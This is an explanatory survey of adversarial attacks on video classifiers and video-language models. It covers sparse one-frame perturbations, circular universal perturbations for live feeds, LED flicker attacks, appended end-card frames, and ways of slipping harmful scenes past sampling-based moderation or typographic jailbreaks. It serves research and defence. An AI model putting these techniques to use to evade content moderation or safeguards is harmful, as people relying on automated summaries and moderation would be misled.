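# Adversarial attacks on video-language models through frames and temporal content

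## How video models read a video, and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an input designed to make the model produce a wrong or unwanted output. Researchers first studied such inputs on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice could turn a correct label into a wrong one. In 2018 they extended the method to video, attacking *action recognition models*, which classify the action in a short clip. More recent attacks target *video-language models*, which are language models that receive encoded video frames along with text and answer in text. People use these models to summarise or moderate footage.

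Many of the available protections come from work on single images. Video gives an attacker more to exploit, because the model processes only some of the frames, compresses those, and has to judge events that no single frame contains. Protections built for images therefore need separate testing on video, especially long video.

### From pixels to an action label

A digital video is a sequence of T still frames. Each frame is a grid of H × W pixels with C colour values per pixel, normally three (red, green and blue), each from 0 to 255. The whole video is therefore an array, or tensor, of T × H × W × C numbers. A clip of 16 frames at 112 × 112 pixels, a common input for older action recognition models, contains 602,112 numbers, and an attacker who controls the file can change any of them.

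An action recognition model turns that array into one score for each action on a fixed list and outputs the action with the highest score. One older design runs an image network, the frame encoder, on each frame and passes the results in order to a recurrent network, which updates a running summary of the clip with each frame. A disturbance in an early frame can therefore carry over into the processing of later ones, which helps explain how the first sparse attack could leave most frames untouched. Models built on 3D convolution process space and time together, using filters that cover a small block of pixels across several consecutive frames and so respond to motion directly. Transformers cut the clip into patches and compute, for each patch, a weighted mix of information from the others across all positions and frames.

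Whatever their design, video classifiers typically take a few dozen frames at most and output a label. Video-language models must handle videos that last minutes or hours, which creates most of the new opportunities for attack.

### From frames to an answer in text

*Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that most video-language models share. The first is *frame sampling*, the choice of which N of the T frames the model will process. *Uniform sampling* takes frames at equal intervals, whatever they show. Research models commonly take 8, 16 or 32 frames. In one of the paper's examples, a two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames, and a model that takes 16 of them gets one every 8 seconds. The other 3,584 frames never reach the model, so a harmful 4-second scene can fall between two sampled frames.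 *Prompt-guided sampling* scores frames by their relevance to the user's question and keeps those with the highest scores, but it still keeps only a few.

A visual encoder then converts each sampled frame into P *visual tokens*, vectors that each represent part of the frame and that the language model reads alongside words. The encoder is usually a network trained on captioned images, such as SigLIP, and it processes each frame separately. Many models share the same few encoders, whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker may have full access to a system's encoder without having access to the rest of the system.

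The next step is token compression. A frame might produce a 14 × 14 grid of tokens, or 196. Averaging each block of four neighbours reduces this to a 7 × 7 grid, or 49. Some models compress much further; LLaMA-VID, a research model, keeps two tokens per frame. Averaging preserves broad features and weakens small, sharp ones, so an object in the corner can lose most of its influence even when the sampler has picked a frame that shows it.

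A small network called the projector maps the surviving visual tokens into the vector space that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the projected tokens and the L tokens of the user's text as one sequence and generates its answer from both.

The reason for all this thinning is a limit on input length. If the language model accepts at most B tokens, then

N·P + L ≤ B

with P counted after compression. Take B = 8,192, the limit that Cao and colleagues cite for GPT-4 and a very small one by present standards, and a text prompt of 192 tokens. That leaves 8,000 tokens for pictures. At 196 tokens per frame, 40 frames fit; at 49 tokens per frame, 163 do. For a two-minute clip this is the difference between a frame every 3 seconds and a frame every 0.7 seconds. For a two-hour film it is the difference between one every 3 minutes and one every 44 seconds. More frames mean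 less detail in each, and a longer video makes the trade worse at any fixed B.

### How current systems sample

Commercial models now accept around a million tokens and sample video much more densely than the research models do. Their developers publish the sampling rules in Google's guide to video understanding for Gemini, Alibaba Cloud's *Image and video understanding* for Qwen, and AWS's *Multimodal understanding* for Nova 2 Lite.

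| System | Default sampling | Long videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, static mode | 1 frame per second, adjustable | Same rate throughout; about 3 hours fit at low resolution, 1 hour at high |
| Gemini, agentic mode (optional) | The model chooses segments and frame rates | It loads only the parts it selects |
| Qwen | 2 frames per second, adjustable from 0.1 to 10 | Even resampling once the count passes a cap; up to 2 hours for recent models |
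| Nova 2 Lite | 1 frame per second up to 16 minutes | 960 frames in total, so the rate falls as length grows |

On a two-minute clip, Gemini therefore processes about 120 frames and Qwen about 240, compared with 16 for the research model in the earlier example. An attack that relies on an 8-second gap is unlikely to work unchanged on these products at their default settings. Even so, Google warns that fast action may lose detail at one frame per second, and AWS recommends keeping high-motion videos under 16 minutes. If Nova caps videos at 960 frames, an hour-long video has a gap of 3.75 seconds between frames. That cap is uncertain because the same AWS page also lists 1,200 frames for a 20-minute video and 2,700 for a 45-minute one. AWS gives the 960-frame cap for the earlier Nova Lite and Nova Pro as well.

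Compression now matters at least as much as sampling. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens for a video frame by default and 280 at the high setting, while a still image gets 1,120 by default. At the default settings, a video frame therefore gets a sixteenth of the tokens that the same picture would get as a still image, so a safety test on still images does not establish what the model will detect in video. At one frame per second, video with audio takes 95 tokens per second, 25 of them for the audio, so a million tokens cover a little under three hours.

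Qwen automatically reduces the detail in each frame when a video is long. Alibaba Cloud publishes code for estimating token use, and with the values for Qwen3-VL-Plus, an older model, each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels across a pair of frames. A pair can have up to 640 tokens, but the whole video can have only about 131,000. At two frames per second, a video reaches that limit after roughly three and a half minutes. Beyond that, each added frame lowers the resolution of all the others. The code cuts an hour-long video to 2,000 frames, which leaves about 131 tokens per pair. A detail that is legible in a short clip may therefore be illegible in a long one, even if the sampler selects the frame that contains it. The newest models have higher limits. *Text Generation and Visual Understanding*, Alibaba Cloud's current list, headed by Qwen4-Max, gives a million-token context and videos of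 up to two hours.

Gemini's agentic mode chooses which parts of a video to load instead of sampling frames by a fixed rule. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a loop in which the model calls an internal tool to load a stretch of frames, audio or transcript, inspects it, and decides what to load next and at what frame rate. Google reports up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. This design could both hinder and help an attacker. Under a fixed rule, anyone who has read the documentation knows roughly where the sampled frames fall, and a model that can go back and look more closely at a suspicious moment removes that advantage. But the model may never load a segment that seems irrelevant to the question, and whoever made the video controls much of what guides the search, including the speech in the transcript. The launch post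 gives no figures for hostile videos.

### Perturbations and access

The classical attack adds a *perturbation*, a change to pixel values, usually small, that alters the model's output. If x is the original video and δ the perturbation, the model receives x + δ. Researchers keep δ small by bounding some measure of its size:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, for example, means that no colour value moves by more than 8 steps.
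- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. It permits a large change in one place if the rest stays small.
- A sparsity limit caps how many pixels, or how many frames, the attacker may touch at all.

These limits come from work on images and fit video imperfectly. Under the same L∞ limit, a 16-frame clip allows four times the total L2 change of a single frame because it has sixteen times as many values to alter. The three measures also don't account for flicker. Two perturbations of equal size can look very different in playback if one stays constant and the other changes from frame to frame.

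An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output. A *targeted* attack must produce a particular wrong output, such as "walking" for a clip of a fight, and is usually harder. A *universal perturbation* works on many videos without being recomputed, which matters for live video, where there is no time to optimise a new perturbation for each clip.

How the attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims the result back to the size limit, and repeats. In a video-language model, only the sampled frames receive a gradient, because the others don't affect the answer. A perturbation tuned to one set of frames can fail entirely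 if the deployed system samples a different set, so an attacker who doesn't know the sampling rule has to perturb every frame or guess which ones will be sampled.

A *black-box attack* works without access to the model's weights or gradients. The attacker can submit many slightly different inputs and watch how the answers change. Each submission is a *query*. Queries cost money and leave a record, and both problems grow with the length of the video. An hour of footage at Gemini's default settings comes to about 342,000 tokens, so an attack that needed ten thousand queries would use more than three billion tokens. Alternatively, the attacker can build the attack on a *surrogate model*, which the attacker controls. An attack that succeeds on a model it was not built on is said to *transfer*, and this is more likely when the two models share parts, such as a visual encoder.

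Cao and colleagues assume less than either route requires. Their attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, weights or sampling rate and can't query it repeatedly, but does know the pipeline's general weaknesses. Attacks usually have to be hard for people to notice, but here the harmful material must be obvious to a human viewer, so that a model that misses it has clearly failed. This rules out single-frame flashes and imperceptible changes, and perturbation norms have no role.

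### What the attacker wants

Attacks on video models serve three different aims, and a defence against one may do nothing for another.

The oldest aim is to make the model misname an action, describe the video falsely, or answer someone else's question incorrectly. The attacker is the person who supplies the video. For example, a surveillance system might label a fight as dancing.

Another goal is to make a safety-trained model give harmful help it would normally refuse. An input that does this is called a *jailbreak*. The attacker is normally the user, who uses the video to get a request past the model's training. The request may be in the typed question, in the footage, or split between them. A *typographic attack* places it as written text inside the image or video. A jailbreak works only if the model understands the content correctly, so it benefits from good video comprehension, whereas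 an attack aimed at a wrong answer tries to disrupt that comprehension.

The third aim is to keep harmful content from being reported. Someone uploads a video with a violent or sexual scene and wants an automatic summary or moderation check to miss it. This puts people at risk if they rely on the model's description instead of watching the whole video. The answer can look normal because the model describes the rest of the video accurately and leaves out only that scene.

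Defences fall along similar lines. A *frame-level guard* checks single frames for safety before the model answers. It comes directly from image moderation, and on its own it cannot judge frames that the sampler skipped or events that are visible only across several frames. A *video guardrail* is a separate model that judges a whole clip or video against a safety policy, though it too has to sample and compress. A *temporal consistency check* tests whether neighbouring frames, or a model's outputs on them, agree as they would in natural video. It suits perturbations that differ from frame to frame, but there is no obvious reason it should catch a smooth, natural-looking video that carries a harmful request.

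### How researchers count successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that produce the attacker's result, as decided by a stated judge. For a classifier, this only requires checking whether the label changed, though papers differ on whether to leave out videos the model already got wrong. The *omission rate* is the corresponding measure for unreported content. It is the share of videos containing harmful content in which the model reports none. Cao and colleagues measure it by asking the model directly whether the video contains, say, violence, and counting each "no". This test is more generous to the model than checking whether a summary mentions the scene unprompted. But a model that always answered "yes" would have an omission rate of zero, so the rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate on harmless videos.

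Jailbreaks are the difficult case because someone has to decide whether a free-text answer is harmful. Researchers usually use another program as the judge, and the choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of attack does. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of videos paired with harmful or harmless-looking questions, tested such judges against human labels. At least three people labeled each of 1,132 question-answer pairs from four families of video-language models, and the researchers treated the majority vote as the truth. They then ran six existing judges and their own score, RJScore, on the same pairs.

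The published error rates imply that people found about half the answers harmful. The last column below shows the attack success rate, calculated from that share, that each judge would have reported on the same answers.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmless answers flagged | Harmful answers missed | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 76.5% | 46.4% | 0.7% | 73% |
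| Beaver-Dam | 69.6% | 9.1% | 51.5% | 29% |
| HarmBench | 77.1% | 2.7% | 43.0% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.5% | 12.2% | 28.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 57% |
| RJScore | 91.0% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 53% |

The success rate ranges from 29% to 73%, even though the models and attacks are the same in every row. Keyword rules like these typically look for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success, even if it is vague or useless, which inflates the rate. Beaver-Dam, HarmBench and Llama Guard 3, which are smaller language models fine-tuned to recognise unsafe text, undercount successful attacks. This may be partly because some questions refer only to something like "the device shown in the video", so a judge that reads only text has to infer the danger from the answer. The two large general-purpose models do better,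 but both flag nearly a fifth of the harmless answers.

RJScore asks Qwen2.5-72B to rate an answer from 1 to 5 and uses the probability the model gives to each rating in place of the single most likely one:

RJScore = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

An attack counts as successful if the score exceeds a threshold τ, and the attack success rate is the share of answers above it. Liu and colleagues chose τ to match human labels as closely as possible, testing each choice on held-out answers. The resulting success rate is within a few percentage points of the rate based on human labels. But the labels all come from one benchmark, and τ might need resetting for other kinds of question or for models that write differently. Success rates from papers that used different judges are not comparable, even for the same model. Comparing two attacks, or a model with and without a defence, is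 much safer when a single judge scored both.

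## Changing a few frames to fool action recognition, 2018 to 2021

An attacker can make a video classifier give a wrong label while leaving most of the frames unchanged. In *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) did this crudely to Google's commercial labelling service. They inserted an unrelated image into three sample videos once every two seconds, or about one frame in 50, and the service labelled each video as if it were only about that image. An inserted image is easy to spot if someone steps through the frames. Later researchers used small perturbations instead and tried to find out how few frames an attacker needs to change.

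### An objective that favours few frames

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked action recognition models that combine a frame encoder with a recurrent network. Their attack is white-box. For a clip x with correct label y, it searches for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ‖δ‖₂,₁ − log(1 − p_y)

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct label after the change. The second term is very large when the model is confident and right, and it falls to zero as p_y does. The first term penalises the size of the perturbation, and the constant λ sets how heavily. Size here means the l2,1 norm, which takes the l2 norm of each frame's perturbation and adds these up over the T frames:

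‖δ‖₂,₁ = ‖δ₁‖₂ + ‖δ₂‖₂ + … + ‖δ_T‖₂

For example, the three perturbations below, each applied to a four-frame clip, have the same total energy (the sum of all squared changes) but distribute it differently.

| l2 norm of each frame's perturbation | Total energy | l2 norm of the whole clip | l2,1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.83, 2.83, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 | 5.66 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

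The l2 norm is the same in every row, while the l2,1 norm is twice as large for the even spread as for the single frame. In general, spreading a change of fixed l2 norm evenly over k frames, instead of putting it all in one, multiplies the l2,1 norm by √k. Wei and colleagues used 40-frame clips, for which this factor is about 6.3.

This accounts for the preference for few frames. The perturbation on the remaining frames goes to zero, rather than just becoming small, because even a small change to a clean frame raises the l2,1 norm in proportion to its size. Suppose the perturbations on four frames have sizes 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the optimiser adds 0.1 to the second frame. The ordinary l2 norm would rise from 4 to about 4.001, so almost any benefit would justify the change. The l2,1 norm would rise from 4 to 4.1. A clean frame therefore stays clean unless changing it lowers the second term by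 more than λ for each unit of perturbation. In one of the paper's examples, the perturbation on the last 20 of 40 frames is almost zero.

With the norm alone, the optimiser determines exactly how many frames change. To control that number, Wei and colleagues added a mask that sets the perturbation to zero on any frames they choose.

### How an early change spreads through a recurrent network

A change to the first frame corrupts the recurrent network's running summary, and the error carries over to later steps even if their own frames are clean. The model produces an output at every step and, according to the AAAI version of the paper by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2019), averages these outputs to get the final label. A change to frame 1 can therefore affect all 40 outputs, while a change to frame 40 affects only the last. The perturbations also shrank towards the end of the clip, even when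 the researchers used the ordinary l2 norm.

They also tested propagation more directly by allowing changes only in the first eight frames. The model still gave wrong labels on the later, clean frames. In one of the four clips they show, the last four frames returned to their correct labels, so the effect can fade with time.

The main experiment used UCF101, a dataset of 13,320 short videos showing 101 actions. The researchers restricted the attack to the first frames of each clip and measured its success rate, known in this area as the fooling rate.

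| Frames changed, out of 40 | Attack success rate | Average pixel change, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 1 |
| 8 | 100% | 8.8 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 15 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 28 |

The attack made larger changes when it could alter fewer frames. The authors judged the altered frames indistinguishable from the originals, but they didn't test this on viewers. Altering fewer frames also takes less computation. One step of the optimisation took 2.85 seconds when it covered all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds when it covered one.

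Wei and colleagues changed 20 of the 40 frames in their transfer tests, so the results are weak evidence about sparse perturbations. They compared a plain recurrent network, two designs that retain information for longer (LSTM and GRU), and a model that averages over frames. Perturbations built on one recurrent network fooled another 82% to 97% of the time, and fooled the averaging model 67% to 77% of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the averaging model's lack of memory, which stops the perturbation from propagating. But a white-box attack on that model succeeded 87% of the time, so an attack evidently doesn't need propagation when half the frames are perturbed. The one-frame result is much better evidence of propagation.

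### Choosing which frame to change

Perturbing the first frames makes sense for a recurrent network, but other models may be more sensitive to changes in other frames. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich et al., 2018) uses gradients to choose which frames to perturb. The target model classifies actions from optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between consecutive frames. It takes 11 frames and computes the 10 flow fields between them, so each frame except the first and last affects two fields. The attack ranks the frames by the average size of their gradients, perturbs the top one and checks the predicted label. If the label is still correct, the attack recomputes the gradients and perturbs another frame.

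At the smallest perturbation they tried, accuracy on UCF101 fell from 74.0% to 3.8%, and the successful attacks changed 2.9 frames on average. Across all perturbation sizes, more than 40% of successful attacks changed a single frame. By comparison, one gradient step applied to all 11 frames at once left accuracy at 25.7%. Updating the gradients between frames mattered more than changing every frame. (Researchers later found ways to search for key frames without gradients, using only queries, as in *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019).)

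Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, made the choice of frame part of the optimisation. Their method, DeepSAVA, works in rounds:

1. Bayesian optimisation proposes a frame. This is a search method for cases where each trial is expensive; it uses the results so far to estimate which untried option is likely to bring the largest improvement.
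2. Gradient descent then optimises two changes to that frame: added noise, and a small displacement of its pixels that slightly warps the picture.
3. The resulting loss goes back to the search, which proposes another frame. After a fixed number of rounds, the best frame gets the final perturbation.

A slight warp moves edges, which can produce a large l2 norm even if a viewer hardly notices the warp. Mu and colleagues therefore replaced the l2,1 penalty with one based on structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images.

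One test used 200 UCF101 clips of 40 frames each and changed one frame per clip. I3D is a 3D convolution model, and Inception-v3 is an image network.

| Model | Wei and colleagues' method, first frame | DeepSAVA, first frame | DeepSAVA, chosen frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame encoder with LSTM | 52.8% | 56.2% | 57.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 42.3% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| I3D | 10.1% | 47.6% | 99.9% |

On I3D, choosing the frame doubled the success rate to almost 100%. It also rose on HMDB51, a second action dataset, from 46.4% to 99.9%. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing robustness in video recognition models*, summarise the one-frame success rate on I3D as 99.5% to 100%. On the LSTM model, choosing the frame added only one percentage point, because the search usually picked a frame near the start anyway.

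The search method is not essential to the attack. Mu and colleagues also tried every frame in turn on 100 videos and got the same success rates, though this took 70 seconds per video instead of 16. They never tested noise alone on a chosen frame, so it is unclear whether the warping is needed once the attacker has the right frame.

### Why one frame can be enough

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) had already shown that noise alone could fool another version of I3D. They attacked each frame position separately in 4,000 clips of 32 frames from Kinetics-400, a large action dataset. On I3D and SlowFast, another 3D convolution model, every fourth frame was far more vulnerable than the rest.

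In I3D, the weak positions were every fourth frame from 3 to 31. The first layer combines five consecutive frames at a time and moves forward two frames at each step. A pooling layer then halves the number of steps again, leaving eight sets of features for the 32 frames. The average weights of the five frames in each window were 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame accounts for almost 60% of the total, and a perturbation there passes into the later layers nearly undiluted. As a result, the model relies mostly on eight of its 32 input frames.

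SlowFast has the same weakness for a different reason. One branch processes every frame, and the other processes only every fourth to save computation. The vulnerable positions were the eight frames that both branches use. The third model, ir-CSN, doesn't skip frames in its early layers, and its vulnerability was fairly even across the clip. It was somewhat higher at the two ends, probably because the network pads the clip with zeros there, which makes a perturbation at the edge stand out. Treating frames more evenly gave little protection, since an attack on the least vulnerable frame still succeeded 75% of the time with a limit of 16 on the 0–255 scale.

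Attacking each model's most vulnerable frame with a limit of 8 succeeded 99% of the time against I3D, 96% against SlowFast and 91% against ir-CSN. With a limit of 2, the rates were still 83%, 73% and 60%. The first frame was not one of I3D's weak positions, which probably explains much of the jump Mu and colleagues saw when they stopped attacking that frame by default. Their clips had a different length, so the positions may not match exactly.

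Hwang and colleagues also showed fifteen people an original clip and an altered one for three seconds each and asked whether they noticed a difference. The viewers reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical clips. The same altered frames were much easier to detect as still images, especially at higher perturbation limits. At normal playback speed, a frame is on screen for only 33 to 40 milliseconds. Perturbation limits based on still-image tests therefore understate what an attacker can hide in a video. An image-based check also has to examine the altered frame, and one that samples 4 of 40 frames at random misses a one-frame attack 90% of the time. However, the altered frame differs from its neighbours, so later defences compare neighbouring frames.

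### Video transformers

These attacks came before transformers were widely used for video classification. Attention lets a transformer use information from every frame when it processes any part of a clip, so changing one frame could plausibly affect the whole result, but there is little direct evidence of this.

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SVASTIN*, reran the methods of Wei and Mu on MViT, a video transformer. The task was harder than in the original experiments because the model had to give a particular wrong label with more than 90% confidence. Both methods succeeded on all 400 Kinetics-400 clips. On UCF101, Wei's method succeeded on 91 of 101 clips and Mu's on all 101. The optimisation therefore works on a transformer. Pan and colleagues don't report how many frames it changed, but their quality scores suggest many. On Kinetics-400, the average structural similarity was 0.74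 for Wei's method and 0.66 for Mu's. If that score is an average over frames, and a completely ruined frame scores about zero, then Wei's method changed at least a quarter of the frames and Mu's at least a third.

*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) compares many more models but includes neither of these sparse attacks. On 100 Kinetics-400 videos, with white-box attacks limited to changing each colour value by at most 8, average success rates were between 62% and 68% for four transformers (TimeSformer, Video Swin, MViTv2 and VideoMAEv2) and between 55% and 77% for convolutional models. Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that the way a model combines evidence across frames matters more than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. This agrees with the one-frame results on I3D and SlowFast, where the weakness came from how the network skips and weights frames. However,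 neither study measures how changing a single frame affects a transformer.

### Clip length and what the attacker must know

The one-frame results come from clips of 11, 32 or 40 frames, and none of the papers measured how success changes with clip length. If a model averages the probabilities from T frames processed separately, changing one frame can shift the gap between two labels by at most 2/T. This limit is 0.25 for 8 frames and 0.05 for 40, so at 40 frames the attack could only succeed where the model was almost undecided. The limit doesn't apply if the model averages raw scores, because one frame can then have an extreme score, or if a recurrent network or a 3D convolution carries the change into the processing of other frames.

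For longer videos, a classifier usually labels several short clips and averages the results. The attacker can change a few frames in each clip. Inkawhich and colleagues did this on whole UCF101 videos, which last 7.2 seconds on average and yield about seven stacks of 11 frames at the rate they used. They attacked one stack after another until the whole video's label changed. At the smallest perturbation, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 3.9%. A longer video would probably require changing more frames, though they could still be a small share of the footage.

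The headline results all assume white-box access, and sparse attacks do much worse without it. When Inkawhich and colleagues applied their perturbations to classifiers that used other optical flow algorithms, the smallest perturbation lowered accuracy only from 69.6% to 62.5% on one and from 68.9% to 65.5% on another. The largest lowered both to about 25%. In Mu and colleagues' transfer tests, which changed seven frames, attacks between LSTM and GRU models succeeded about 85% of the time in both directions. Between I3D and the recurrent networks, the success rate was 50% to 64% in one direction and only 9% to 10% in the other. The paper's discussion implies that I3D was the harder target, but its table is labeled the other way around.

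The attacker must also deliver the altered pixels intact. Mu and colleagues found that saving a clip as a compressed video can remove added noise. They report that their warping survives short compression, but give no success rates to support this.

The remaining assumption is that the attacker knows which frames the model will process and in what positions. In SlowFast, the most vulnerable frame is number 29. If the clip starts one frame later than expected, the perturbation is at position 28, which only one of the two branches processes. Sparse sampling makes the problem worse, because when a model takes only 16 frames from a two-minute video, a single altered frame placed at random has a 0.4% chance of being among them.

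## Pixel changes that work on live video, 2018 to 2026

An attacker who alters a live camera feed doesn't have the finished clip and can't know which frame the model will treat as its first. Computing a perturbation as the video arrives is also too slow. Even on a single frame, one step of Wei and colleagues' optimisation took more than twice the 0.04 seconds between frames at 25 frames per second. Attackers therefore turned to universal perturbations, which need no more optimisation for ten hours of video than for ten seconds.

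### One perturbation for every clip

Li, Neupane and colleagues dealt with both limits in *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2019; an earlier version was *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, 2018). They attacked C3D, a 3D convolutional model that slides a 16-frame window along the stream and scores the actions in each one. They assumed white-box access and a way to alter the feed before it reaches the classifier. The attacker wants the classifier to miss one kind of action, such as an elderly person falling in a care home, and to label everything else as usual, because a system that mislabels every action would attract attention. Old footage spliced into the feed would also attract attention, because the people and the weather wouldn't match.

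Their method trains a second network, the generator, before the attack. It turns a vector of random numbers into 16 frames of perturbation, with no value above 10 on the 0–255 scale. Each training step adds these frames to a batch of clips, runs the results through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts the generator to lower

λ · Σ_target −log(1 − q) + Σ_other −log(q)

Here q is the probability that the classifier gives to a clip's correct label. A target clip with q = 0.9 adds 2.3 to the first sum, compared with 0.1 for a target clip with q = 0.1. For all other clips, the penalty grows as q falls. The constant λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding the target action relative to keeping other clips correctly classified.

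A perturbation built this way still depends on timing. The attacker repeats the 16-frame perturbation, so a window that starts eight frames late contains the second half of one copy followed by the first half of the next. Training on clips with every possible starting point doesn't help, because the window cuts the perturbation itself in two. On one clip of a person applying lipstick, the perturbation worked at only four of the 16 possible offsets.

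Li and colleagues dealt with misalignment by making the perturbation circular. During training, they moved frames from the end of the perturbation to the front and summed the loss over all 16 such shifts. Any 16 consecutive frames of the repeated perturbation match one of these shifts, so the training covers every misalignment the attacker could meet. They tested it on UCF101 with "apply lipstick" as the target action.

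| Perturbation | Window start | Target clips misclassified | Other clips still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, all actions | Known | 84.0% | 45.2% |
| One target action | Known | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| One target action | Average over 16 offsets | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| One target action, circular | Average over 16 offsets | 84.0% | 87.5% |

The circular version works almost as well as the non-circular one when the timing is right, and about 16 percentage points better when the timing is unknown. However, errors on the other actions rise from 8.2% to 12.5%, an increase of about half, which an operator who tracks the system's accuracy might notice. These rates are for single windows. A deployed system smooths its scores over many overlapping windows before it labels an action, and Li and colleagues don't report how often a whole event would go undetected.

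The attack was harder on Jester, a dataset of hand gestures that differ mainly in how the hand moves. For the gesture "sliding hand right", the circular perturbation succeeded 85.1% of the time across all offsets, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary one, but errors on the other gestures rose from 9.6% to 19.0%. The simplest circular pattern, one perturbation repeated on every frame, did about as well as the 16-frame version on UCF101. For the Jester gesture "shaking hands", it hid 70.9% of the target clips, but the classifier got only 54.8% of the other gestures right. A fixed pattern is apparently enough when a model can recognise the action from the scenery, but less reliable when the model has to follow motion.

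Even an attack on a single frame can work without precise timing. Hwang and colleagues made a universal version of their one-frame perturbation and report that it remained effective at an unknown offset. They had already found that a perturbation computed for one weak position in I3D or SlowFast often works at another.

### Colour flicker, and a test with a real lamp

Li and colleagues tested their attack only digitally, using software to add the perturbation to the pixels. They suggest that an attacker could cover the camera lens with a transparent foil carrying a fixed pattern, but they didn't try it. Projecting a detailed pattern onto a scene with pixel-level alignment would be even harder.

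Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, avoided the alignment problem by removing spatial detail from the perturbation. They added one colour offset to a whole frame and a different one to the next, so that the video flickers. The version of I3D they attacked takes 90 frames, so the attacker chooses 90 × 3 = 270 numbers, compared with 13.5 million for a perturbation that can alter every pixel value separately. Each frame on its own looks only slightly tinted or differently lit, so a check for strange textures in single frames would not detect the attack.

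To make the flicker harder to see, Pony and colleagues penalised its thickness and roughness. Thickness is the average size of the offset, as a percentage of the full pixel range, and roughness is the average change in the offset from one frame to the next. Roughness seems to matter more to viewers. In one juggling clip, the researchers judged a smooth flicker with a thickness of 7.5% less noticeable than a jumpy one with a thickness of 3.0%.

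| Attack on I3D | Success rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for one video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Universal | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| Universal, any offset | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

They got the last row by shifting the pattern at random during training, much as Li and colleagues did. The table also shows that a universal pattern needs larger pixel changes. A thickness of 1% is a change of two or three steps on the 0–255 scale, while 18% is about 46 steps, and Pony and colleagues say that people can see this pattern. Hwang and colleagues criticise the method for this reason, citing research in which viewers detected changes over time more easily than changes within a frame. An obvious flicker could still work on a system that nobody watches, or where people would blame a faulty lamp.

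With offsets this large, some of the damage comes from flicker itself, whatever its pattern. Random flicker at the same maximum offset as the universal attack (20% of the pixel range) fooled I3D up to 48% of the time, so optimising the pattern accounts for roughly half of the universal attack's 93% success rate. The order of the pattern's values matters a great deal. When Pony and colleagues shuffled them across frames and colour channels, the success rate fell to 42%. Patterns transferred between three related 3D convolution models succeeded 56% to 75% of the time, only 12 to 17 points better than the best random flicker on the same model.

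The physical test used a colour LED bulb, controlled by a computer over Wi-Fi, in a room where a person performed actions in front of a camera. Because a lamp can't emit negative light, the researchers set it to about half brightness and varied the light up and down from there. They also smoothed the pattern, because a bulb needs time to change colour, and calibrated the bulb's colours to the camera's. In one version, they recorded the scene and computed a flicker for it, then used that flicker on a similar scene with different clothing and positions. I3D labelled a person ironing as "drawing" while the attack ran. The label changed after a delay because the model's 90-frame buffer takes 3.6 seconds to fill at the camera's 25 frames per second.

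A second version used the universal pattern with no prior knowledge of the scene. Pony and colleagues provide example videos for both versions but no success rate. The videos show that the attack can work with real light, but not how often it does. The 83.1% figure comes from digital tests. The attacker also has to control a lamp that lights much of the scene, which is plausible in a living room but much less so on a street in daylight.

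### Perturbed frames after the ending

An attacker can also avoid fitting a perturbation to unknown footage by leaving the original frames unchanged. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) add a few frames to the end of a clip, such as a black screen with the words "thanks for watching", and perturb only those. Viewers are used to ending cards and have little reason to study them. The card is the same for every video, so the optimisation always starts from the same picture. Chen and colleagues think this is why their perturbations transfer between videos better than ones added to the original frames.

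Their classifiers received 28 frames, 24 from the original video and the rest from the attacker. The universal attack had these success rates:

| Model | UCF101 | HMDB51 |
|---|---|---|
| P3D | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| I3D on ResNet | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| C3D | 98.1% | 96.9% |
| ResNet3D | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| I3D on Inception | 69.3% | 2.3% |
| Frame encoder with LSTM | 47.1% | 45.7% |

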